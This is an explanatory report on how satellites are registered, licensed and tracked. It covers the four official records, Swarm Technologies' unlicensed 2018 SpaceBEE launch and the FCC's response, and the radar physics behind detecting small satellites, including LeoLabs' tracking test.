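# Unauthorized and Unregistered Satellites: How Well States Know What Is in Orbit

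## The four records of what is in orbit

More than 17,000 working satellites circle the Earth, and nobody keeps a complete list of them. States learn what is in orbit from four records. A government files a planned satellite's radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that records such claims. A national regulator grants the operator a licence. After launch, radar and telescope crews, mainly from the US military, add the objects they observe to a tracking catalogue. Later, a government reports the satellite to a public UN register.

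If a satellite reached orbit without any state's permission, tracking crews would most likely see the object but notice nothing irregular about it. Other records might show a refusal or lack an entry for the satellite, but someone would have to compare them to find the problem. Such a case arose in 2018, when Swarm Technologies, a US start-up, sent up its first satellites after the US regulator had refused to authorize them.

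### Where the satellites are

Nearly all working satellites fly in one of two regions, low Earth orbit and geostationary orbit. The European Space Agency's annual *Space Environment Report* (ESA, 2026) sets the upper limit of low Earth orbit at 2,000 km. A satellite there circles the Earth in roughly one and a half to two hours, so it crosses the sky of any one ground station quickly and passes over several stations in a day. Geostationary orbit lies about 35,800 km above the equator, where one circuit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth. The satellite therefore appears stationary from the ground, and a fixed dish can serve it for years. Operators compete for positions along this single ring, and a position together with the frequencies claimed for it is called an orbital slot. ESA uses a slightly looser definition of geostationary orbit, which includes any orbit between 35,586 and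 35,986 km that tilts up to 25 degrees from the equator.

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps a running count of satellites on his website, Jonathan's Space Pages. On 26 November 2026 its *Satellite statistics* listed 17,316 active satellites, about 94% of them in low Earth orbit. Starlink, the internet constellation of the US company SpaceX, accounted for 11,177. The geostationary ring held far fewer, about 571 when McDowell last broke the figures down by orbit type in October 2025, though most of those are large and expensive.

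CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)*, a public version of the US military catalogue, showed 17,422 active satellites on 15 November 2026, a difference of about a hundred from McDowell's November count. The counts were taken eleven days apart, so launches and re-entries may account for some of the gap, but deciding which satellites are active also takes some judgement. McDowell warns in *Active Catalog Column Descriptions* (2025), part of his General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT), that the status of a satellite that does not manoeuvre "is often a guess". His November count included 2,295 such satellites, or 13% of the total.

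### Who writes each record

Two of the four records come directly from the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* in outer space, known as the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including private ones, which require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is liable for damage the object does to another party to the treaty, on the ground, in the air or in space. Lawyers call each such state a launching State. Under Article VIII, the state that carries an object on its registry, called the State of registry, keeps jurisdiction and control over it. These duties can fall on different states for the same satellite.

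States authorize satellites through national licences, and each state decides how to divide the work among its offices. *The need to improve registration practices in the context of space traffic management* (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the United States the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio use of commercial satellites, while the Department of Transportation oversees commercial launches. The regulator decides before launch, based on the operator's written description of the satellite. Each country keeps its own files, which contain nothing about operators who never applied. They do include failed applications, which is why the FCC had Swarm's satellites on file.

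The ITU filing usually starts earlier, while engineers are still designing the satellite. *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration* (Allison, 2023) describes the steps. A national administration sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a technical description of the frequencies and orbit it intends to use. The Bureau checks the description against the Radio Regulations, a treaty that allocates frequency bands to uses, and publishes it in a fortnightly circular. Other governments check the circular for possible interference with their existing or planned systems and negotiate where they find any. The administration must complete these steps and bring the frequencies into use, which requires a satellite operating on them, within seven years of the first filing. The Bureau then enters the frequencies in its Master International Frequency Register, and other states must take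 them into account when assigning their own.

Most frequencies are allotted first come, first served. This rewards early filing, and some filings describe satellites that nobody has built, known in the trade as paper satellites. The ITU says the Bureau periodically reviews the Master Register to improve its accuracy. But the Register records claims to frequencies, so a satellite that never transmits, or transmits without a filing, has no entry of its own.

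Of the four records, the tracking catalogue is the first to draw on observation. A US military unit, the 18th Space Defense Squadron, maintains the main catalogue and publishes most of it on Space-Track.org. Its numbering starts with the rocket that carried Sputnik in 1957 and ran out of five-digit numbers in July 2026. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues put the smallest objects in it at 6 to 10 cm across. They also note that the catalogue is separate from the official US registry, which the State Department has maintained since 1977, and that the squadron assigns numbers to objects without waiting for anyone to register them.

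The public version has deliberate gaps. McDowell's *Object Catalogs* notes that it gives a cover name and launch date but no orbit for certain military and intelligence satellites of the United States and its allies. A 2018 policy released some of this material, and Breaking Defense (2019) reported that a number of US satellites had lost their "no elements available" label as a result. In November 2026, CelesTrak still marked 477 active satellites as restricted, presumably mostly satellites of this kind. It marked another 55 active satellites as lost.

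The UN Register comes last in a satellite's life. The United Nations has kept one since 1962, and the Registration Convention, in force since 1976, obliges launching States to supply it. The State of registry first enters the object in its own national registry and then notifies the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). Masson-Zwaan and colleagues list what the notice must contain:

- the launching State or States
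- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- four basic figures for the orbit: the time of one circuit, the tilt, and the highest and lowest points
- the "general function" of the object

The Convention sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable". UNOOSA estimated in July 2025 that states had registered about 88% of all satellites, probes and other spacecraft (*United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*).

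UNOOSA publishes what it receives and adds only administrative information, so any errors in the submissions are published too. In the 1990s McDowell checked the US entries for military satellites and found orbits in which officials had not converted nautical miles to kilometres, and others that were "entirely spurious".

| Record | Who writes it | When | Basis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
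| ITU filing | A national administration; the ITU's Bureau examines and publishes it | From the design stage, up to seven years before the frequencies come into use | Declaration | Satellites without a filing; whether a given object is the one in the filing |
| National licence | A national regulator, from the operator's application | Before launch | Declaration | Operators who never applied; most foreign satellites |
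| Tracking catalogue | Chiefly the US military | From soon after launch until re-entry | Observation | Objects smaller than about 6 to 10 cm; the orbits of some military satellites; many objects of unknown origin |
| UN Register | The State of registry, through UNOOSA | Days to years after launch | Declaration | About one satellite in eight; regular updates of the orbit; any detail of function |

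### Existence, identity, responsibility and function

Knowing about a satellite can mean knowing that it exists, which object it is, which state is responsible for it, or what it does. A state may know one of these things well and another not at all, and much confusion about unauthorized satellites comes from treating them as a single question.

The catalogue is the only one of the four records that can show an object exists without relying on someone's report. UNOOSA uses it for the Online Index it runs alongside the official Register. To find satellites that no state has reported, its staff search Space-Track.org, ESA's database, media reports and blogs. But observation also misses objects. ESA separates "catalogued" objects, whose orbits a surveillance system maintains, from "asserted" ones, which no such system has reported but which must exist given the design of the mission. The usual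 example is a rocket stage that burns up before radars have detected it repeatedly. Of the 88 objects connected with nuclear power sources that have entered Earth orbit, nine are only asserted. ESA acknowledges that other objects are neither catalogued for any length of time nor deducible from a mission's design, and it leaves them out of its statistics.

Identity is harder to establish, because a radar crew sees only a moving point and has to work out what it is. McDowell writes that the link between a catalogue number and a physical satellite "is an inference". Crews sometimes swap the numbers of two objects or reassign a number to a third. In one of his examples, three similar-looking CubeSats (small satellites built in units of 10 cm cubes) leave the same vehicle and fail immediately, so nobody can match the three tracked objects to the three satellites. The US catalogue then uses names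 such as "OBJECT C", while McDowell assigns the satellites to the objects arbitrarily and flags the matches as uncertain, which keeps his totals by country correct.

Identifying satellites is a routine problem on rideshare launches, in which one rocket carries many satellites belonging to different owners. For each such launch since 2018, ESA has measured how long trackers took to identify the satellites. It stops counting after twelve months and notes that some satellites may never be identified. Trackers would therefore see an unapproved satellite launched among dozens of approved ones, but for a while they would not be able to identify it.

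The number of unidentified objects in orbit depends heavily on the catalogue. CelesTrak's table lists only nine of its 35,211 objects as "unknown". ESA's table for the end of 2025 lists 11,087 of 44,964 objects, about a quarter, as unidentified, which in ESA's usage means that nobody can trace them to a launch and say what they are. Much of the difference probably comes from how the catalogues are compiled. ESA merges the US data with a Russian catalogue, in which, according to McDowell, many objects are of unknown origin. The US military keeps a separate class of "analyst objects" out of its public catalogue, which is a large part of the reason that the public list has so few unknowns. Satcat's *Frequently asked questions* explains that these objects are tracked infrequently, are confused with close neighbours, or cannot be matched to a known launch.

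Few of the unidentified objects are in low Earth orbit, where ESA counts just 45 among 25,060 objects. Most of the other unidentified objects are on higher or more elongated orbits. This is fairly reassuring about unknown satellites in low orbits, at least those that sensors can keep tracking, but much less so about those in high orbits.

Responsibility for a satellite is a legal relation, so it cannot be established by observation alone. The UN Register is the natural place to look, since registration settles which state holds jurisdiction. The licence shows which state authorized the operator, and the ITU filing names an administration, but only as the claimant of the frequencies. Tracking helps indirectly, because if trackers can tie an object to a particular rocket, the state from whose territory the rocket was launched is a launching State, whether or not anyone has registered the satellite.

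None of the four records provides a check on a satellite's function. The regulator relies on the applicant's description. The ITU's Bureau examines whether a radio plan fits the rules on interference, which has little bearing on what else the satellite does. The UN Register lists whatever phrase the State of registry supplies under "general function". Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states agree to tell the UN and the public about the nature and conduct of their space activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and the article does not provide for inspection in orbit.

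Outside observers can sometimes learn more about a satellite's purpose than the official filings state. McDowell thinks he can match most secret satellites to a particular programme with high confidence, and his own catalogue classes payloads by purpose, such as communications, imaging or navigation. This works because a military programme tends to have a history and a characteristic orbit. Behaviour alone is weaker evidence. ESA cautions that a manoeuvre to avoid a collision can look just like a routine orbit correction, and declines to infer more from such data. Equipment inside a satellite may not produce any behaviour that outsiders can observe. If two satellites had the same size, radio and stated purpose and flew in similar orbits, but one also carried a bank of processors that its owner had never mentioned, their entries could match in all four records.

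## How Swarm's satellites were launched after the FCC refused them

The engineers Sara Spangelo and Benjamin Longmier founded Swarm Technologies, a start-up from Los Altos, California, in 2017, and its funders included NASA, the US Navy and the National Science Foundation, according to Quartz's *The first illegal satellite launch came with a $900,000 penalty*. Swarm planned to sell cheap, slow data links to sensors in remote places, using satellites it called SpaceBEEs. Each measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 cm and weighed about 300 g. They are known in the trade as 0.25U satellites because each is roughly a quarter the size of a standard CubeSat unit.

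### The application and the refusal

In April 2017 Swarm applied to the FCC for an experimental licence to operate four SpaceBEEs and two earth stations, ground antennas that exchange signals with satellites. The *SWARM Orbital Debris Assessment Report* (2017), submitted with the application, gave a launch date of 15 September 2017. Swarm planned to deliver the satellites a month before launch to Spaceflight, a Seattle broker that finds places for small satellites on other organisations' rockets.

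In August 2017, Swarm's *Response to FCC's International Bureau/Satellite Divisions Concerns* (2017) answered questions from FCC staff about collisions. Each satellite would unfold an antenna in two segments, 49.5 cm long and 0.1 mm thick, and the staff wanted to know whether Swarm had left these out of its calculation of collision risk.

The larger worry was tracking. Satellite operators use orbits measured by the US military's Space Surveillance Network to avoid collisions. Swarm knew that its satellites were small for that network to track and offered two remedies. A GPS receiver on each satellite would report its position, though only while the satellite was working. Reflectors along the narrow sides would strengthen the echo for any radar working in the Ku band, a range of high radio frequencies.

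The FCC rejected Swarm's application in December 2017. Anthony Serafini, then head of its Experimental Licensing Branch, explained why in a letter quoted in *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer*, from the American amateur radio association ARRL. He wrote that the SpaceBEE satellites were smaller than the size at which detection by the Space Surveillance Network "can be considered routine", and that their radar reflectors would help only the small part of the network that uses the Ku band. He added that unless the satellites could be tracked as well as a 10 cm cube, operators of other spacecraft could not reliably tell when to avoid one or plan how to do it.

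Forrester (2018), in *FCC considering stance on micro-satellites*, reported that the FCC also refused the application because Swarm had yet to coordinate its frequencies with other users. Swarm later told the FCC that Orbcomm, the only company already operating in the band, had approved its plans. The passages ARRL quotes all concern tracking, which seems to have been the real obstacle. The FCC dismissed the application "without prejudice", so Swarm could apply again with a different satellite.

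### The launch and the first transmissions

The FCC's refusal came late in the launch preparations. The launch had slipped from September to January, and Swarm planned to deliver the satellites a month before lift-off, so they were probably due around mid-December. It is unclear whether they left Swarm before or after the refusal letter arrived.

Swarm filed a second application, for a different set of satellites built to the full 10 cm CubeSat size. *FCC Enforcement Monitor*, a law firm's bulletin, reports that Swarm filed it on 8 January 2018 and that the FCC approved it the following month (Flick, Cohen and Kessler, 2019). According to Teslarati, the original four satellites were already on the Indian rocket when Swarm filed this application.

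The rocket, a Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), lifted off on 12 January. It released the SpaceBEEs at about 500 km, roughly 80 km below the orbit Swarm had described to the FCC. Swarm Technologies' *Exhibit A* (2018), filed that June, attributes the change to adjustments by the launch operator and lists the satellites' US catalogue numbers, 43139 to 43142. Anyone matching those objects to the refused application by orbit would have had to allow for the difference in height.

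Swarm then exchanged signals with the satellites for more than a week through earth stations in Georgia. The FCC's investigators established this later, according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. When the FCC approved the second application in February, apparently nobody at the agency knew that Swarm had already put the four refused satellites into orbit.

### Who could have stopped it

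Swarm knew the most about the refusal and could most easily have kept the satellites off the rocket. It had the refusal letter and about a month in which to ask Spaceflight to remove them. Nor could it plausibly claim that it didn't know the rules. *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* (Henry, 2018) quotes Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy group, who pointed out that Swarm must have known it needed a licence because it had applied for one. He also cautioned that university teams building CubeSats are sometimes unaware of the requirement.

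Swarm's motive for going ahead is less clear. The Space Review's *Unlicensed swarms in space* (2018) recommends making it easier for small satellites to rebook, so that fear of losing a place on a rocket does not tempt their owners to cut the licensing short. Swarm may have had that fear, as its launch had already slipped by four months, but this is a guess.

Spaceflight, the launch broker, could have refused to load the satellites, but it told GeekWire that it had not known of the FCC's decision. In March 2018 its president, Curt Blake, said he had always assumed that people without approvals would not launch. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home* reported that he told a conference in June that Swarm had "misrepresented" its regulatory status to Spaceflight. The two statements are compatible, but the first suggests that Spaceflight had no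 firm practice of asking to see the licence. The company later said it would check licences rather than rely on customers to regulate themselves. The Space Review judged that Spaceflight had acted in good faith on what Swarm told it. The FCC made no finding in its order on whether Swarm had misled Spaceflight.

The rocket belonged to the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), a government agency, so the launcher and the Indian state were nearly the same party. Swarm's filing names ISRO and its commercial arm, Antrix, as the launch operator. ISRO could have demanded proof of a US licence, and had reason to, because India, as a launching State, could be liable for any damage. It is unclear whether ISRO or Antrix asked for proof, or what either knew of the FCC's refusal.

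The FCC knew it had refused the application, and it knew from the debris report that the satellites would go to Spaceflight, the launch broker. Sending Spaceflight a copy of the refusal might have kept the satellites off the rocket, but if Spaceflight's account is right, nobody sent one. The Department of Transportation presumably had no launch licence to withhold, because the rocket was Indian and launched from India. US military trackers saw the satellites only after release, and checking licences was not their job. The Space Review described a "silo" between the agencies that hold data on activity in space and the agencies that issue licences.

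Nobody therefore had to bypass a safeguard to launch the satellites. The FCC did not control the rocket, and the people who did had apparently not heard about the refusal.

### How the FCC found out

In Compliance's *Company to Pay $900,000 for Unauthorized Satellite Launch* reports that the FCC learned of the launch in March 2018. The earliest trace of this is an e-mail of 7 March, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside* (Serafini, 2018), which told Swarm that the FCC had suspended Swarm's second approval for further review. The FCC's International Bureau wanted time to assess what the "apparent unauthorized launch and operation of four satellites" and "related statements and representations" meant for Swarm's fitness to hold a licence, so the agency had also begun to doubt what Swarm had told it.

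News of the launch reached the public two days later, on 9 March. FCC officials therefore knew, or strongly suspected, before the story broke.

It is unclear from the sources how the FCC learned of the launch. The FCC wrote in its *Order* (2018) only that Swarm admitted the launch "after the Commission discovered it". A tip from another company, a reporter's request for comment or a staff member's search of the catalogue of tracked objects would each fit the dates. It would be useful to know whether officials discovered the launch by comparing the catalogue with the licence file and noticing that they clashed, or learned of it by luck from a journalist's call.

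The SpaceBEEs had been in orbit for 54 days when Serafini wrote his e-mail. The delay came from the lack of somebody who knew both that the four satellites were Swarm's and that the FCC had refused them, rather than from a lack of tracking. Dan Ceperley, the head of LeoLabs, a company that sells tracking data, said that its system had been following them automatically "even before we knew they were special".

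The satellites' radio transmissions became public even later. In mid-2018 IEEE Spectrum, which was following the case closely, still reported that the satellites had been silent in orbit. The public learned of the week of contact with Georgia only in December, from the settlement. The investigation also uncovered earlier unauthorized tests. In 2017 Swarm had tested its radios between weather balloons and ground stations, some of them on cars driving around Palo Alto, and it had tried out satellite and earth-station equipment. The FCC credits Swarm with identifying these tests itself during the investigation. No record of objects in orbit could have shown them. The FCC learned of them because Swarm wanted to stay in business and so had reason to answer its questions.

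### The warning to the industry

The FCC first responded publicly on 12 April 2018, with an enforcement advisory on satellite licensing that did not mention Swarm. In the advisory, which Henry's article quotes, the agency wrote that breaking the rules "can and will result in enforcement action". An official told the trade publication SpaceNews that this might include fines.

Much of the advisory was aimed at launch companies. The FCC warned that they might have to remove a satellite already loaded into a rocket or its release device if it had no current FCC authorization, which could disrupt the launch for other customers. This is a serious threat on a rideshare flight, where one customer's delay holds up all the others, so launch companies have a reason to ask for proof of authorization early.

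The FCC also told launch companies to be wary of a customer who starts looking for another country's licence late in the preparations, because the first regulator may have found a problem. It conceded that customers commonly choose between regulators at the start of a project.

Private companies soon said they would refuse unlicensed satellites. Rocket Lab was due to launch Swarm's second set of satellites in April. Its head, Peter Beck, said the company would not fly spacecraft without the relevant approvals. Blake said in June that Spaceflight would probably not place a satellite in its release device, usually done about 30 days before launch, unless the owner had a licence, and would certainly not put an unlicensed one on a rocket.

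In April 2018, ARRL (2018) relayed criticism that the FCC itself was driving makers of small satellites abroad through confusion and erratic enforcement. If so, a sterner warning might reduce the number of unlicensed US satellites partly by pushing more makers to other countries.

### The settlement

Forrester reported on 3 May that the FCC had passed the case to its Enforcement Bureau. In June, while the case was still open, Swarm asked to switch on the satellites' transmitters about four times a day, for about two seconds each time, so that they could send down their GPS positions for other operators to use. The FCC (2018) allowed limited contact from 24 August, for tracking data only. The GPS device was one of two that had failed to win Swarm a licence the year before, but now that the satellites were in orbit, more data on their positions could only help.

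The commissioners adopted a settlement, called a consent decree, on 14 December 2018 and published it on 20 December. Swarm admitted that it had launched and operated the satellites unlawfully and had run the other unauthorized tests. It agreed to pay $900,000 and to follow a compliance plan for five years.

For the first three years, Swarm also had to report its launches to the FCC in advance. According to GeekWire, it had to file a first report within days of signing a launch agreement and further reports until five days before lift-off. If it lacked FCC approval at any of these stages, it had to tell the launch company and the broker and have its satellites removed from launch preparation. This addressed the failure of January 2018 fairly closely, since Spaceflight says it never heard that Swarm lacked approval, but the requirement applied only to Swarm.

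The FCC declined to use its heaviest sanction, a hearing on whether Swarm was fit to hold any licence, unless important new evidence came to light. This was the question raised in the e-mail of 7 March. When the FCC made this decision, three full-sized SpaceBEEs had already gone up with its approval, on a SpaceX rocket on 3 December.

O'Rielly (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, called the penalty "probably not significant enough to deter future behavior" and placed more hope in the bad press. He also disclosed that the penalty was originally lower, though he did not give the figure. The Enforcement Bureau had negotiated a sum with Swarm, but two commissioners asked for a vote by the full Commission, and his colleagues then rejected the sum and sent the bureau back to negotiate. O'Rielly accepted their wish for a higher penalty but thought it a departure to reject a sum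 that the bureau and a company had already agreed on. Chairman Ajit Pai had given the commissioners 48 hours' notice of the draft. Pai (2018), in *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai*, credited their comments with "a better outcome".

O'Rielly was probably right about the sum, though $900,000 was a lot for a company that had announced no funding beyond government grants. Delay may have hurt Swarm more. It lost its place on Rocket Lab's April flight, and by early June it was telling the FCC that it "urgently" needed to show partners, investors and customers that its network could work. The approved satellites flew about eight months later than planned. Swarm would also need the FCC's consent for every future satellite it wanted to operate from the United States, which gave the agency more power over the company than any single fine could.

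### What became of Swarm

Swarm applied for its commercial network on 21 December 2018, the day after the FCC published the settlement. Ten months later, on 17 October, the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) licensed a constellation of 150 satellites measuring 11 by 11 by 2.8 cm. They were a centimetre wider than the ones the FCC had refused in 2017 and had the same thickness. Swarm expected to launch 506 satellites over the fifteen years of the licence to keep 150 working, because satellites at these heights wear out or fall back to Earth.

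Two companies had objected. Orbcomm argued that Swarm had ignored an agreement on sharing the frequencies, and the FCC answered that the agreement bound only the companies that had made it more than 20 years earlier. SpaceX complained that Swarm had understated the risk of collision, partly by leaving the antennas out of its calculations. FCC staff had pressed Swarm on the same point in August 2017.

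The new satellites would fly no higher than 550 km, somewhat below the 580 km in the first application. The unauthorized flight may also have helped Swarm's case. In June 2018 Swarm told the FCC that the Space Surveillance Network had been tracking all four SpaceBEEs by normal means without a gap, and IEEE Spectrum confirmed that each had a live entry in the catalogue. Swarm could not have offered this evidence in 2017. If it influenced the FCC, Swarm benefited from its offence, and a fine of this size would not fully cancel that benefit. This does not make the original refusal unreasonable, since in December 2017 nobody had yet shown that the network could track such thin satellites.

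In its *Application* (2020), Swarm Technologies sought access to US customers for up to 450 more satellites, which Germany would authorize. According to the FCC (2020), Swarm also asked to launch up to 16 satellites with engines, and this time SpaceX supported the use of propulsion. SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021.

### A failed check and a successful punishment

This can be seen as a failure. The FCC refused the application because it wanted to keep four hard-to-track satellites out of a busy region of space, and they went there anyway. The penalty came eleven months after the launch, too late to keep them out of orbit, and it did not bring them down. The satellites had no engines, and Swarm estimated that they would stay in orbit for four and a half to five years.

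The FCC's response can also be judged more favorably. The agency knew about the launch within eight weeks and immediately stopped Swarm's next one. Swarm eventually confessed and was fined, and the launch broker became stricter. The Space Review believed this was the first unauthorized launch of a commercial satellite, which would mean the FCC had no earlier case to learn from.

Both accounts are accurate, but the second depends heavily on the kind of company Swarm was. Swarm had applied for a licence, so the FCC already had a description of the satellites and had refused them in writing. It had offices in California and earth stations in Georgia, so the FCC, whose powers rest on radio law, could easily act against it. It also planned to sell a service, and could hardly have done so for long without telling customers that the satellites existed. If a company had never applied, communicated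 with its satellites from abroad and didn't need US customers, the FCC would have had far less evidence to find and almost no leverage over it.

Later FCC penalties provide little evidence of whether penalties would deter a launch like Swarm's, because they concerned companies that the FCC already supervised. In 2023 the FCC settled with the television company DISH, which had run short of propellant and retired a satellite 122 km above the geostationary ring instead of the 300 km its licence required. In 2024 the FCC settled with R2 Space over FCC rules on unauthorized transfers and imposed a three-year compliance plan.

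The most useful change was probably the one at Spaceflight. A fine deters only companies that fear being caught, whereas a broker that asks for the licence can keep an unlicensed satellite off the rocket. However, as the FCC pointed out in its advisory, a customer refused by one regulator can seek a valid licence from a more lenient one and show that to the broker.

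## How satellites are detected and identified from the ground

The FCC rejected Swarm's application in 2017 because it doubted that US military trackers could reliably follow satellites as small as Swarm's. The smallest satellite that trackers can follow depends on the radar, the distance and the satellite's shape. To identify a satellite, trackers detect an object, work out its orbit from repeated passes, enter the orbit in a catalogue and match the entry to a named satellite. When a launch carries many satellites, matching is the hardest step.

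### From an echo to a catalogue entry

The US military usually knows about a launch before any satellite reaches orbit. Its satellites high above the Earth detect the heat of rocket engines, according to The Verge's *Why the Air Force still cannot identify more than a dozen satellites* (2019). They were originally meant to warn of missiles, but they also alert ground crews when to start looking.

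A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. The delay gives the object's distance, the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar, and the strength gives a rough idea of its size. Telescopes record reflected sunlight, which gives the object's direction and brightness but not its distance. They need a dark, clear sky. Detection fails if the echo is too weak or if the object never crosses a sensor's field of view. In 2018 the tracking company LeoLabs had two radars, in Alaska and Texas, and could follow only objects in orbits tilted at least 30 degrees from the equator.

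A single pass covers only a short stretch of the orbit. Describing the full orbit takes six numbers at a stated time, for example three for position and three for velocity, and crews refine them with measurements from many passes. The US military publishes the results as "two-line elements", a compact format that anyone can use to predict roughly where the object will be. In its survey of small-satellite technology, NASA warns that two-line elements are too inaccurate for predicting collisions and do not include an estimate of their error.

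The calculation can go wrong when semi-automated software matches a measurement to the wrong object, since an echo doesn't identify its source. According to *Orbit Determination and Differential-drag Control of Planet Labs Cubesat Constellations* (2015), the software can give one object another's name or mix measurements of both in one calculation, producing an orbit that may fit neither. Small satellites are most affected because their echoes are faint and changes in the thin upper atmosphere keep altering their paths. Over a few months, the error in a single satellite's published position could range from less than 1 km to several hundred kilometres.

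Adding an object to the catalogue also takes judgement. In The Space Review's *Assigning an identification to a satellite, revisited*, a former US orbital analyst says that when he was unsure an object was large or stable enough to track regularly, he classed it as an "analyst object", which the military leaves out of its public catalogue. He moved it to the catalogue only if sensors kept detecting it. Analyst objects are now numbered in the 80,000s.

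Analysts also have to decide which launch an object came from, and the former analyst thinks the catalogue contains many errors. He proposes a check based on the orbital plane. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swings each orbital plane around the planet's axis, at a rate that depends on the orbit's height and the cosine of its tilt. Objects from one launch start in the same plane and swing at nearly the same rate, so when the angles of their planes are plotted over time, they form a single line or nearly parallel lines for months. An object from another launch will usually start at a different angle or drift away.

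Comparing orbital planes can tie a stray object to a rocket, but it can't distinguish between satellites that left the same rocket, because they share a plane. In one of the analyst's own examples, he correctly grouped the 11 objects from an April 2024 launch but mistook one of them for light debris. The US military later catalogued it as Korsat-1, a payload.

### Why size and distance matter

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the satellite, so the power reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return. The received power therefore falls with the fourth power of the range:

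received power ∝ radar cross-section ÷ range⁴

Radar cross-section measures, in square metres, how strongly an object reflects radar. For a metal sphere much smaller than the radar's wavelength it follows another steep rule:

radar cross-section ∝ diameter⁶ ÷ wavelength⁴

The echo's power is proportional to the sphere's diameter to the sixth power because the radar wave drives electric charges across the whole sphere in step, as in a tiny antenna. The strength of the re-radiated wave is proportional to the sphere's volume, and so to its diameter cubed, and the wave's power is proportional to the square of its strength.

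Shrinking a sphere from 10 cm to 5 cm makes its radar echo 2⁶, or 64, times weaker, and doubling its distance from the radar makes the echo 2⁴, or 16, times weaker. Both changes together weaken it 1,024-fold. A radar that can just detect a 10 cm sphere at 1,000 km could therefore detect nothing smaller than a 16 cm sphere at 2,000 km.

A radar echo from a satellite in geostationary orbit, at 36,000 km, is about 1.7 million times weaker than one from 1,000 km. Sunlight is equally strong at both heights, so the light a telescope receives weakens only on the way back, by a factor of about 1,300. This is largely why trackers rely on telescopes for high orbits. Two companies, ExoAnalytic and Slingshot Aerospace, operate worldwide telescope networks.

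The sixth-power rule holds only while the sphere's circumference is well below the wavelength. It works fairly well for a 10 cm sphere, which has a circumference of 31 cm, when observed by LeoLabs' first radars, which used wavelengths of about 70 cm. The US military's Space Fence uses the S band, with wavelengths between 7.5 and 15 cm, so the 64-fold figure no longer applies to the same sphere. At that size, part of the wave travels around the back of the sphere and interferes with the reflection from the front, so the echo rises and falls as the sphere grows. For spheres much larger than the wavelength, the radar cross-section is close to the area of the sphere's outline, and halving the diameter reduces it only by a factor of four.

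A satellite's measured radar cross-section can differ greatly from the area of its outline. LeoLabs measured a radar cross-section of 0.39 m² for Stella, a 24 cm sphere whose outline covers 0.045 m². Interference of this kind probably explains part of the difference. Satellites' corners, panels and antennas also affect the measurement, and a single antenna can reflect more than the rest of the satellite.

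### What radars can see today

The Space Fence, on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, began operating in March 2020. NASA says it can track objects smaller than the previous limit of about 10 cm, but does not give the new limit. In 2019, space-policy analyst Brian Weeden told The Verge that people expected it to add 100,000 to 200,000 objects to the catalogue. The increase has been much smaller. The catalogue held more than 20,000 objects in 2019, and NASA now says the US military tracks more than 50,000. It is unclear whether the Space Fence detects fewer small objects than expected or the military does not maintain orbital data for most of them.

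LeoLabs had seven working radar sites on several continents in 2024. An earlier edition of NASA's survey reported that the company planned to track objects as small as 2 cm and catalogue more than 250,000 of them. The current edition mentions only plans to track objects close in size to those the US military tracks. The company sells operators precise tracking of satellites as small as 1U.

Nobody tracks most smaller debris individually. NASA estimates how much there is by sampling it with powerful radars. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) includes such measurements for 2024 and 2025 and identifies millimetre-sized debris as the most likely to end a mission in low orbit by piercing the spacecraft. A working satellite could hardly be that small, so the objects that matter for detecting satellites are those a few centimetres across or larger.

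### LeoLabs' test of Swarm's satellites

In 2018, while the FCC was still investigating the unauthorized launch, Swarm paid LeoLabs to track its four satellites. LeoLabs' *Trackability and Detectability of the SpaceBEE Satellites* (2018) compares them with six other objects: two 1U CubeSats released from the same rocket and orbiting at the same altitude, and two 0.5U satellites and two metal spheres in higher orbits. Using data from 2018 up to 24 October, LeoLabs counted how often it tried to observe a pass of each object with its two radars and how often it succeeded.

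| Object | Size | Approximate height | Attempted passes with a detection | Median radar cross-section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceBEE-1 to -4 | 0.25U | 500 km | 70–75% | 0.11–0.13 m² |
| STEP Cube Lab | 1U | 500 km | 67% | 0.10 m² |
| AO-92 | 1U | 500 km | 58% | 0.05 m² |
| AeroCube-6A and -6B | 0.5U | 650 km | 44–48% | 0.11–0.14 m² |
| Stella | 24 cm sphere | 800 km | 63% | 0.39 m² |
| Rigidsphere-2 | 1.12 m sphere | 800 km | 72% | 0.94 m² |

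Swarm's satellites did better than 1U satellites four times their volume. The comparison with the higher objects is less impressive because distance weakened those objects' echoes. Rigidsphere-2 reflects nearly eight times as strongly as a SpaceBEE, but orbiting at 800 km instead of 500 km weakens its echo by a factor of about 6.6, so the radars received roughly equal power from both. The AeroCubes reflect about as well as the SpaceBEEs, but distance weakens their echoes by a factor of nearly three. The fair comparison is with the 1U satellites, but there are only two of them.

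The design also favoured Swarm somewhat. LeoLabs gave Swarm's satellites high priority and attempted between 459 and 478 passes for each, compared with about 400 for each 1U satellite. Dividing detections by attempts corrects for most of this difference, but frequent tracking also improves the estimate of a satellite's orbit, which helps the radar point in the right direction next time. The cross-sections presumably come only from passes when the radars detected something, so they may be too high for any satellite that the radars often missed.

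LeoLabs could usually locate the satellites to within 60 to 120 m. In its text, LeoLabs claims an accuracy better than 1 km about 95% of the time, but its table gives 83% to 97%, depending on the satellite.

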